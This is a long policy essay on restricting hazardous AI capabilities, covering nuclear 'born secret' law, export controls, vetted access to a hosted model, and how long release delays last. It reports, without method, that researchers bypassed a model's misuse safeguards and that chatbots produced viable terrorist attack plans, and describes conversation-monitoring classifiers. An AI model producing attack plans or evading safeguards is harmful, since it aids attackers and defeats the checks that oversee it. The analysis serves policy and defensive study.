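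A data filter cannot be bribed, but building one requires somebody to collect hazardous documents, and that collection is worth stealing. The greater danger is probably that DNA suppliers might check customers less carefully if they believed AI companies had dealt with the problem. In the original example, the barrier in the model cuts average deaths from 1,000 to 500 a year. If laxer screening then doubled each remaining attempt's chance of success, the average would return to 1,000. If it tripled that chance, the average would rise to 1,500, more than with no barrier in the model.

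A developer that filters its training data could make the same mistake by releasing a more capable model than it otherwise would. These are reasons to retest the later barriers after adding a new one, and not to relax other safeguards because of an untested filter. An extra layer can still improve safety. Nuclear plants have many layers, and their safety record would be much worse without containment buildings.

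### A pre-mortem and its predictions

In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper, Antonia Juelich and colleagues. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a plan has failed and work out what could have caused the failure. This one examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions.

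In an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper explained that a major event means a terrorist incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, thresholds that also appear in some AI laws. He expects the first such event to involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded hosted one.

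A major attack carried out with a well-safeguarded hosted model would prove him wrong, but his expectation covers most other possibilities. It would be more informative if he said which of the two was likelier. Investigators would also have to agree on whether the safeguards had been poor, and after a successful attack everyone would be tempted to say they had been. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* shows how much such wording matters. One of its forecasts was about governments restricting the release of an AI system. An export-control directive cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but it didn't count because the models had already been released.

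The evidence may also be skewed toward hosted models, because a provider can search its records for an attacker's questions, while a model run on a private laptop may leave nothing for the police to find. Early cases could therefore make hosted models look like the main problem even if most attackers preferred open ones.

Some evidence is already available, mostly about attempts. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, said they had used AI for years. It also cites a November finding by the US Government Accountability Office that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks. All four are hosted models, so the barriers in them evidently can fail, though a plan is a long way from a working biological weapon.

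The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats?* is more sceptical, arguing that many of the feared uses remain hypothetical and that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable tools to sophisticated ones. If so, AI might make bombings and propaganda easier without bringing many people closer to engineering a pandemic. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* likewise predicts that the effect will be cumulative rather than revolutionary.

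Failed plots could provide better evidence without waiting for 50 deaths. Investigators could record which model each group of plotters used, whether they had removed its safeguards and where they got stuck. If plotters repeatedly gave up because a filtered model gave them useless answers, that would support putting a barrier in the model. If they easily found an unfiltered copy and failed only when a DNA supplier refused the order, spending the money on screening would make more sense.

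## Can the law treat knowledge itself as dangerous? The Atomic Energy Act

A government would need a legal basis to require a barrier in the model. American law mostly lets people publish dangerous facts and punishes them for what they do or intend. The main exception is knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons, which Congress has treated as secret since 1946, no matter who works it out. This rule is the closest American precedent for restricting model weights because of what people can learn from them.

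### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category of information called Restricted Data. This category covered all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except data that the new Atomic Energy Commission considered safe to publish. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which is still in force, kept nearly the same definition but added the design of weapons. Congress wanted American companies to build nuclear power stations, so the 1954 act also relaxed the test for releasing data, requiring only that publication pose no "undue risk".

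Ordinary information becomes classified when an official decides that it should be, but anything that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, as Quist explains in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*. This is why people call it "born secret" or "born classified". A private citizen could even create Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it.

| | Ordinary classified information | Restricted Data |
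|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An order from the president | An act of Congress |
| What makes it secret | An official's decision | Its subject |
| Whose information | The government's | Anyone's |
| How the secrecy ends | An official lifts it, or a set date arrives | Officials have to lift it |

Classification under the Act's regulations is less automatic than the phrase "born secret" suggests. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary can classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, and only in writing. When officials assess new information, they must consider whether it is already so widely known that classifying it would make the system less credible. If they still have significant doubt, they cannot classify it. Quist, commenting on an earlier version of these rules,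 questioned whether the Act allows such discretion. It is therefore unclear whether a private design is legally secret before the Secretary or deputy secretary classifies it.

Creating Restricted Data is not a crime in itself. The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* sets a maximum sentence of life in prison for people who pass it on intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. People who only had "reason to believe" it would do either face up to ten years. Under a separate section, *Disclosure of Restricted Data*, current and former officials, contractors and licensees commit an offence if they knowingly disclose the data to an unauthorised person, even if they expect no harm. The maximum penalty is a $12,500 fine.

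The government can also ask a court for an injunction, an order that would block publication before it happens. For model weights, this power would matter more than the penalties, because punishing a developer would not retrieve copies that others had already downloaded.

### United States v. Progressive

In 1978, *The Progressive*, a left-leaning political monthly, asked the freelance writer Howard Morland for an article about nuclear secrecy. Morland (2005) later described himself as a nuclear weapons abolitionist. He was a former air force captain who had taken only a few science courses at university. *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981), a book by four physicists who supported the magazine in court, reports that he spent six months reading, visiting weapons plants and museums, and interviewing officials. His article explained how a hydrogen bomb works.

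The magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy in February 1979 and asked it to check the facts. Officials replied that parts of the article were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The editors refused, and the government sued on 8 March. Goodale (1979), in *'Born Classified'*, pointed out that the government's theory did not require it to show that anyone had leaked the information or that an official had ever classified it.

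The government admitted that some of the material was already public, but argued that the danger lay in presenting "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". This resembles Bostrom's point that finding the right facts can take most of the effort.

Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) gave weight to the skill Morland had needed to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones. But he also found, relying partly on evidence from the physicist Hans Bethe, that the article contained vital concepts that were not public. The case was therefore not a clean test of whether a person can create Restricted Data by combining only public facts.

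Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, because it takes a large and sophisticated industry, but he thought the article might still help a medium-sized country "by-pass blind alleys" and get the bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct that mistake, while wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war, which nobody could undo. He did not estimate how much the article raised the risk of such a war, so Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about Pascal's wager applies to his argument.

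The magazine's lawyers soon learned that the government had declassified two secret weapons reports by mistake and left them on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years. In June, Warren refused to lift the injunction. He could not tell whether foreign agents had seen the reports, but he held that the government's error had not legally put them in the public domain.

Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, brought the case to an end. He had been running a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public sources, which the first person whose entry the Department of Energy classified would win. He put his own design in a letter to a senator, and the department classified that too. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter on 16 September, and the government dropped its case against *The Progressive*. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the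 appeal on 1 October, and the magazine published Morland's article in November. A year later, the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone.

### What the case settled

The case settled very little. To grant a preliminary injunction, Warren had to find only that the government was reasonably likely to win at trial, and the case never went to trial. He did hold that the Act was neither too vague nor too broad, that it applied to magazine articles, and that the injunction did not violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, says the opinion still provides a precedent for decisions about classification. But other courts are free to disagree with it, and no appeals court ruled on these questions.

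It remains unclear whether Congress can make secret the conclusions of a private person who used only public sources. The government also argued on appeal that the First Amendment does not protect technical information, and no court decided that either. DeVolpi and colleagues thought Hansen's letter gave the government a convenient reason to drop the case while leaving the doctrine intact.

### Private work that the government classified

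In 1976, John Aristotle Phillips, a physics student at Princeton, designed an atomic bomb on paper using only public information. Phillips, who called himself a below-average student, wanted to show that if he could design a bomb, almost any intelligent person could. He concluded that the government needed to guard plutonium better. Zhang and Henderson write in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

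Quist describes several earlier disputes in which the people involved complied. In 1950, *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article by Bethe and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the late 1960s, four companies stopped their research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, after the Atomic Energy Commission asked them to. *The Progressive* was the only private party to refuse and face a lawsuit.

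Formal decisions to classify private inventions are also rare. In June 2001, the Secretary of Energy classified parts of SILEX, a privately developed method of enriching uranium with lasers. Secrecy News at first reported that this was the only such case, then corrected the report after current and former officials recalled two more. One involved a different laser enrichment technology, and the other the company KMS Fusion in the early 1970s. Secrecy News treats Morland's article as a different kind of case, because the government had already developed and classified the ideas in it.

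Most of these inventions were ways of enriching uranium. When the government has applied the doctrine to new private work, it has mainly protected methods of making the scarce material, and only occasionally work more directly related to weapons.

### Could weights be born secret?

Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson, who study AI and law at Princeton, argue that an open-weight model might itself be born secret if the public can retrieve nuclear weapons information from its weights. The secrecy would begin when training put the information there. It might apply to the whole model or only to the weights that encode the information, though those would be hard to separate from the rest. If a provider hosts the model and can filter its outputs, perhaps only the outputs would be Restricted Data.

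The Act's wording is broad enough to make this plausible. It applies to people who communicate a "document, writing, sketch, photograph, plan, model, instrument, appliance, note, or information" that involves or incorporates Restricted Data. Congress presumably had physical models in mind in 1946, but the list includes appliances, which people use rather than read, so the law was never limited to text. The current regulations also cover anything in electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information. An encrypted bomb design looks like random numbers until a program decodes it, but publishing it with the password would still be illegal.

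That comparison works well for a passage the model has memorised. It works less well if the model derives a design from ordinary physics, because the weights then hold the ability to derive it. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment could also produce a secret design, but the government classified their work, not the physicists themselves. A skilled enough reader could also derive Restricted Data from a physics textbook, yet the regulations presume that basic physics is unclassified.

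A court could look at how much the user has to contribute. If someone with no knowledge of weapons can get an accurate design by asking plain questions, the model reveals the secret much as a document would. But if users have to supply the central ideas and recognise the right answer among several wrong ones, most of the secret comes from them.

Only people with security clearances could judge the answers in such a test, and the regulations forbid them to confirm whether published information is accurate. An injunction against a particular model could also reveal that its answers were correct. DeVolpi and colleagues, who complained about this in 1979, say that nobody outside the weapons programme could have known Morland's description was essentially correct until the government said so in public court papers. Officials would therefore have to test models privately before release. Zhang and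 Henderson want clear thresholds and an official testing process, because small developers lack the contacts in government that large ones have.

Most developers who publish weights don't intend to injure the United States, so a prosecutor would have to show that they had "reason to believe" the data would cause harm. Zhang and Henderson think Warren made this easy to prove, because he seemed to assume it once the government had shown that the information was dangerous. They suggest that prosecutors could also use a company's own public warnings about nuclear risk. But a developer who had received no warning from officials would have a better defence than *The Progressive*, which officials had warned by telephone and in person. Using companies' public warnings against them would also give them a reason to stop testing for nuclear knowledge or to stop publishing the results.

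Zhang and Henderson's reading would also affect state governments, because the Act may give federal authorities sole control over nuclear information. That could invalidate the parts of state AI laws that deal with such information. Apart from the Act, federal officials have little to rely on; Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* notes that the White House has no specific authority to block a model's release. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) treats the Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, a step that would go further than classifying a model that holds nuclear secrets.

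The Act offers little protection against models from abroad. It would not stop a Chinese company from publishing weights in China, though prosecutors might try to apply it to an American website that hosted copies. By then the weights would already be public, as the contents of Hansen's letter were once the newspaper had printed it.

### Are weights protected speech?

Even if the Act covers weights, the First Amendment might protect a developer's right to publish them. In 2024, the Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and others warned the US government that export controls on weights might be unconstitutional. They cited court rulings that protect source code, the human-readable text of a program.

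Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, disagrees, arguing that the reasoning in the source code cases does not extend to weights. In the best known of these cases, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, wanted to publish an encryption program. An appeals court sided with him because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. The court later withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government settled, but other courts followed the ruling's reasoning. Weights are different, Rozenshtein argues, because a programmer can understand source code by reading it, but even an expert learns almost nothing from reading a list of billions of numbers. He therefore regards weights mainly as instructions to a machine.

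He allows some exceptions. A restriction might violate the rights of people who want to use a model, though most of them use hosted models and don't need the weights. If someone published weights as a political protest, the First Amendment would apply, but the government could still win if it had an important reason unrelated to suppressing speech and restricted no more speech than necessary.

The government would have trouble combining Rozenshtein's argument with Zhang and Henderson's. It would have to argue that weights contain information, so the Act applies, and that they are machinery, so the First Amendment does not. Both claims can be true, since a bomb component incorporates secrets without being speech. But if the government bans a file because of what people could learn from it, the ban looks much like a ban on a book.

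Even if weights count as speech, a court could still block their publication. Warren stopped an article that everyone agreed was speech, after finding that publishing it would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. The government would struggle to show such harm from a model whose users would still need fissile material, unless it could point to a country that already had some.

The government asked *The Progressive* to remove only certain technical passages. A developer cannot reliably remove a few facts from a finished model, so an injunction would probably suppress the whole model, including its harmless uses. This gives a court a reason to refuse the injunction. It also gives developers a reason to filter weapons material out of the training data, while it is still text they can delete.

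### Secrecy and control of materials

Nuclear secrecy worked best before any law required it. In 1940, American physicists agreed to withhold papers on nuclear fission. One of these papers showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists had ruled graphite out because of a faulty measurement, so they relied on heavy water and never had enough of it for key experiments. Quist thinks their programme might have gone quite differently if they had seen the American result. The result was new, very few people knew it, and the German scientists happened to need it.

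Secrecy about weapon design was less effective after the war. Spies gave the Soviet Union the American design, and the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment designed a weapon without secret sources. In the 1954 Act, Congress moved away from secrecy by letting other countries have information about reactors and relying on safeguards to keep them from using the reactors for weapons. DeVolpi and colleagues criticised official secrecy but agreed that it can slow the spread of nuclear weapons. However, they estimated that a country starting from Morland's article would still need a development programme costing billions of dollars. There is no public evidence that the article helped any country build a hydrogen bomb.

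Control of fissile material has probably done more than secrecy to limit proliferation, especially to small groups. Secrecy has helped most where it kept the material scarce. The centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan took from a job in the Netherlands in the 1970s gave Pakistan a way to enrich uranium, which Libya later lacked. By this reasoning, the case for applying the Act to AI would be strongest for a model that could design a cheap enrichment method, rather than one that could explain how a bomb works.

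### Biology and hacking

The Atomic Energy Act restricts nearly a whole field of knowledge and then lets officials release parts of it. Congress could do this in 1946 because the government had built the field in secret and employed or paid most of the people in it. Biology, by contrast, developed in universities, hospitals and companies around the world, and its results appear in open journals. The current nuclear regulations presume that information about biology and medicine is unclassified. Under a born-secret rule for dangerous pathogens, vaccine researchers would need official permission to discuss much of what they write with colleagues.

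The Federation of American Scientists foresaw this problem in the *Progressive* case. It told the court that genetic engineering might one day produce means of destruction that nobody should publish, while also raising questions the public needed to discuss. Warren held that the likely harm would have justified his injunction even without the Act. In theory, then, a court could block the publication of a paper about a pathogen. But it would have to rule on each paper separately, and the government would need to learn of the paper before publication and prove that it would cause immediate harm.

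Voluntary restraint like that of 1940 is easier to apply to biology, though it may not last. In December 2011, an American advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details of two studies in which researchers had made bird flu spread between ferrets. The journals held the papers back, then published both in 2012 after the board saw revised versions and recommended publication.

A born-secret rule would make even less sense for hacking. If a volunteer found a serious flaw in a program that hospitals use, a rule like the Atomic Energy Act's would make the details secret at once, and the volunteer could not legally tell the program's maintainers unless they had security clearances. Security researchers already use a more limited kind of secrecy. They report a flaw privately and commonly give the maintainers about 90 days to fix it before publishing the details.

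That practice works for a specific flaw but not for a model that can find new ones. Much of such a model's skill probably comes from ordinary code, so no list of secret facts would cover it. A law aimed at the model would have to restrict a capability, and the rules on Restricted Data were designed only to restrict data.

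## What restricting capability would involve, and how long it would last

The born-secret rules cover only nuclear data, so a government that wanted to limit other dangerous capabilities would need different tools. It could make developers filter their training data, let only vetted people use certain hosted models, test models before release, stop developers from publishing some weights, restrict exports, or require better protection against theft.

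| Option | What it acts on | Which hazard it reaches | Main cost | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required data filtering | Training text | Specific information, mainly in biology | Weaker models for neighbouring science | Until somebody retrains the model |
| Vetted access | Users of a hosted model | Information, know-how and autonomous execution | Identity checks, false alarms, less privacy | Until an open-weight model catches up |
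| Pre-release testing | The decision to release | Whatever the tests measure | Delay and staff time | One model at a time |
| Limits on releasing weights | Publication | Everything the model can do | Lost research, competition and private use | Until a developer outside the rule publishes |
| Export controls | Transfers to foreigners | Everything the model can do, before publication | Lost foreign customers, staff and testers | Until foreign developers catch up |
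| Protection from theft | The stored file | Everything the model can do, before publication | Security spending, slower work for staff | Until rivals build their own |

Filtering training data is the only one of these measures that still gives some protection after the weights are published, because the knowledge is missing from every copy. The protection is modest, since further training can restore the knowledge, and filtering does little about hacking. Most of the other measures control who gets a capable model, and when. Testing restricts capability only if somebody is willing to delay or change a release after a bad result.

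Protecting model weights from theft restricts legitimate users the least, because they can use a hosted model without having the weights. Vetting a model's users also achieves little if a rival can steal the weights. On 5 June 2026, President Trump told defence, energy and intelligence officials to help companies secure their data centres and advanced AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

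### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic used vetted access when it released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 has "the same underlying model weights as Mythos 5". Anthropic offered Fable 5 to everyone, with extra protections against misuse in hacking and biology. It gave Mythos 5, without some of those protections, to a small group of partners who defend important software.

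Fable 5's main protection is a set of classifiers that monitor each conversation. If they detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. The classifiers also look for distillation, in which somebody collects a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. At launch, Anthropic said that the switch to Opus 4.8 happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

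Some professions were affected more than that average. Anthropic set the classifiers to catch most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, so biologists often got the weaker model. It planned to let some vetted biologists use Fable 5 without the biology safeguards, while keeping the safeguards against hacking. It also began storing all traffic on these models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, so that staff could investigate attacks spread over many requests.

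Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so the hazard in those weights is the same. The effectiveness of vetted access therefore depends on Anthropic keeping the weights secure and on nobody else publishing a model that can do the same things.

### The June 2026 order

On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as people logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

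The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. It argued that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to such bypasses, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all releases of new frontier models. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

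Officials and the company spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Fortune (2026), the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the two weeks were spent ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about misuse, and computing power for joint research.

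Anthropic also tested whether the bypass had given anyone anything new. It reported that every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could reproduce the most serious result in the Amazon report. If so, the bypass added almost no risk. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but others can easily check the claim, and the government has not published evidence against it.

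The company has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for such bypasses. It would score how much more a bypass lets the user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easy it is to find. The first criterion tests marginal risk, so an official using such a scale in June would have had to check what Kimi K2.7 could already do before switching anything off.

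The episode did show how quickly a government can act on a hosted model. Two models went out of use worldwide within hours of a single letter, and the developer then changed the safeguards for every user at once. A letter to Zhipu could not remove or change the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded. The order was extraordinary by all three of Narayanan and Kapoor's criteria: it was based on predicted harm, it burdened a company and customers who had not attacked anyone, and it came in a private letter, without new legislation.

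### Is access to a model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly for computer chips and chipmaking equipment going to China. No earlier letter had covered every foreign national.

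The rule Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users from a set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, so it was an odd basis for excluding civilians elsewhere, such as a nurse in Denmark. Commerce did not explain in its letter what military use the models would serve. It also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

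The harder legal question is whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Export law covers sending technology abroad and also "deemed exports", which are releases of technology or source code to foreigners inside the United States. A Fable 5 user gets answers but never sees the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and decided in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not, by itself, a release.

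Commerce could reply that distillation lets a foreign company extract much of a model's ability through its answers. But the rules on deemed exports exclude finished programs, which pose a similar problem because engineers can sometimes work backwards from them to the source code. Alan Rozenshtein raised another theory, that a particular answer might count as controlled technology if somebody needed it to develop a controlled item. This would fit a model that explained how to build an enrichment plant. But the June letter covered the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers.

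Weights fit export-control law better because they are the technology itself, and giving them to a foreigner is probably a release. But the rules exempt widely disseminated software, and a developer who publishes weights disseminates them widely. In January 2025, the Biden administration wrote a rule that would have controlled the weights of some advanced models, but not those whose weights were public. The Trump administration rescinded it that May.

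American export law is therefore clearest about private transfers of secret weights and least useful once weights are public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. A lawsuit challenged the June order on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the order a week later, so the legal status of hosted access is still unsettled.

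Broad controls can also hamper safety work. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, warn that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the danger. The June order could have had a similar effect, because its wording would have barred the British AI Security Institute from continuing to test Fable 5's safeguards.

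### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an order that took a much gentler approach. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gives agencies 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models".

Agencies also had to design a voluntary scheme for developers. A company can ask whether its model is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the government and the company choose together. The section on testing cannot be used to create a compulsory licence for new models. That limit applies only to that section, so it did not stop Commerce from demanding a licence under export law.

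The order does not mention open-weight models, but White House officials told developers on 4 August that the testing scheme would exempt these models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported soon afterwards that officials had said they might include them later. Officials could do so without the president signing anything new, because the exemption is in the scheme and not in the order.

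The government finished the scheme in August but did not publish it. In September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked for its release, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted that officials had left most open-source developers out of the preview they gave to large companies. In mid-October the text was still secret. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models the scheme covers.

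One argument for the exemption is that the best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones, so by testing hosted models the government learns what open ones will probably be able to do some months later. Another is that the government wants American open models to spread. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* quotes the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as hoping to make them "the preferential adoption by planet Earth". He thinks conventional regulation would be out of date within 48 hours.

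The exemption is a backwards way to deal with hazards in the weights, though, because open-weight models need testing before release more than any others. An American scheme could invite Amazon and Reflection, which have published capable models since August, although it could not compel Moonshot or Zhipu to take part.

The order's tests cover hacking but not biology, where a missed danger could do the most harm. The scheme is also voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service warns that it may miss dangers if major developers decline to join, if officials define the covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that companies that don't join could find it harder to win government contracts, which gives them some reason to take part.

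### Europe's rules and developers' own thresholds

The European Union's AI Act is binding and requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. It exempts open-source developers from some of the paperwork.

Stricter duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Open-weight models in this class are not exempt, and neither are Chinese companies that offer their models in the EU.

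Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order them to restrict or withdraw a model. The EU AI Act does not require approval before release, however, and withdrawing an open-weight model would not remove copies that people had already downloaded. For these models, the Act therefore has to deter careless releases through the threat of fines, which should influence companies with large European sales more than developers with none.

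The amount of computing used to train a model is easy to check, but it is a rough guide to danger. A small model trained on pathogen data might be more hazardous than a large one that writes advertisements. The Commission can therefore add models below the threshold, and it needs to keep doing so because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls every year.

Some developers set thresholds based on what a model can do. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people make known weapons, and the higher one, CB-2, if it could do the same for new weapons. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

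Companies decide for themselves whether they have crossed such a threshold, while competitors are waiting to release. Outside testers can reduce that problem, but only if they get access before the company decides.

Developers of open-weight models need lower thresholds, and Zhipu, one of the most important of them, has accepted this in principle. In the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Concordia AI and Zhipu write that safeguards can reduce some of the risk from a hosted model, but an open-weight developer cannot count on any after release. They propose considering together what the model can do, who might misuse it, where people will run it, and how well society could withstand the misuse. A model that is unacceptable to publish now could then be acceptable in a later year, when software owners have caught up with their repairs. Zhipu helped write the framework about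 two months after the weights of GLM-5.3 became available, so its next release will be a better test of the commitment.

### The industry letter and Chinese models

The industry letter supporting open weights, dated 24 July 2026, has more than 200 signatories. Anthropic did not sign it. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which circulated in August, gives the text. The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that altered copies are hard to trace. They still oppose a ban, partly for Saxe's reason that defenders need equally capable models, and partly because outsiders can find and fix weaknesses in a model they can examine.

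The signatories also share Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about everyone depending on a few models. They could have cited the June order, which cut off all of one company's customers from its best models in an evening. The order would not have affected an organisation running an open-weight model on its own machines. The signatories' other reasons are mostly economic: open weights lower prices and keep customers from depending on one supplier.

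The letter's security argument is about hacking. It does not discuss biological weapons, and a model's expertise in those is much less useful to defenders than its expertise in hacking. Many signatories sell the chips, cloud services and software that people use to run open models. Neither point undermines the case for open weights in general, but the letter does not show that a developer should publish weights containing detailed weapons expertise.

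In a related criticism, Tech Policy Press agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but argues that the campaign went too far if it meant that open models should be exempt from requirements to reduce risk. The campaign's immediate target was a suggestion from administration officials that they might restrict Chinese open models, in response to allegations that Chinese companies had distilled American models.

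Some proposals would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that sanctions are "on the table". The House Homeland Security Committee has proposed building a competitive American alternative, tracking where Chinese models are running, sharing information about threats and penalising illicit distillation. Remler (2026), in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, also seeks a policy between banning the models and ignoring their risks.

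These proposals combine two aims. One is to keep American companies from depending on Chinese software, as many rural phone networks once depended on Huawei equipment, which cost Congress $5 billion to replace. A ban on commercial use could help with that. The other is to prevent misuse, but a ban would do little here because criminals willing to rob a bank would also ignore a download ban. The House committee's example of misuse is a series of break-ins at South Korean financial institutions this autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

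Restricting American open models would do even less to keep capabilities from attackers while stronger Chinese models are available. An essay in Just Security argues that restrictions would probably not slow China's progress and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models.

### How long a restriction lasts

A capability becomes public as soon as any developer that has it publishes the weights. Suppose company A develops a dangerous capability now, B matches it in five months and C in nine.

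| What the companies do | When anyone can download the capability |
|---|---|
| A publishes at once | Now |
| A never publishes; B and C publish at once | Month 5 |
| A and B never publish; C publishes at once | Month 9 |
| A never publishes; B waits six months; C publishes at once | Month 9 |
| A never publishes; B and C each wait six months | Month 11 |

B's six-month wait gains only four months, because C publishes first. Each further company that agrees to wait adds some time, but the delay still ends when the first company that does not wait publishes. If a thief copies A's weights in month two, the delay is two months for whoever gets the file, whatever B and C have promised.

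A is in roughly the same position as Anthropic with Mythos Preview, which GLM-5.3 matched about five months after Anthropic announced it. On Raschka's broader index, the best American open-weight model in early December was 84 days further behind than the best Chinese one. If every Chinese developer had stopped publishing, the delay on that index would have grown by at most 84 days. Such a stop could really happen, since the House Homeland Security Committee reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, though its reasons may have little to do with safety.

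These figures are the delay for one capability. If developers hold back each new model, defenders keep a head start of similar length for as long as open-weight models lag behind. A policy that delays each capability by only five months can therefore be useful for years. It would stop being useful if open-weight developers caught up, which distillation may help them do. Classifiers that detect distillation could therefore have value beyond their effect on any single user.

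This head start is Toner's adaptation buffer, and its value depends on when defenders start work. For example, if attackers can exploit a new capability freely until defenders finish a 12-month repair, society is exposed for 12 months when there is no delay. A five-month delay cuts the exposure to seven months if defenders start work at once. If they wait until the weights are public, society is still exposed for 12 months, starting five months later.

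| Defence | Time it takes | Share that a five-month delay covers |
|---|---|---|
| Updating an office computer | 11 days | All |
| Updating a hospital scanner at its next service | 90 days | All, if the fix already exists |
| Repairing DNA screening software, as in 2024 | 10 months | Half |
| Putting the new US policy on DNA orders fully into effect | 11 months | A little under half |
| Cleaning the air in most public buildings | Many years | Very little |

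Delay can still help in biology, despite the last three rows. Defenders can begin those projects before anyone has built the dangerous model, as they have with DNA screening. A delay also gives researchers time to find out whether the danger is real. An eight-week laboratory trial like Active Site's fits into five months if the staff, laboratory and analysis plan are ready beforehand.

### Necessary, useful or futile in each domain

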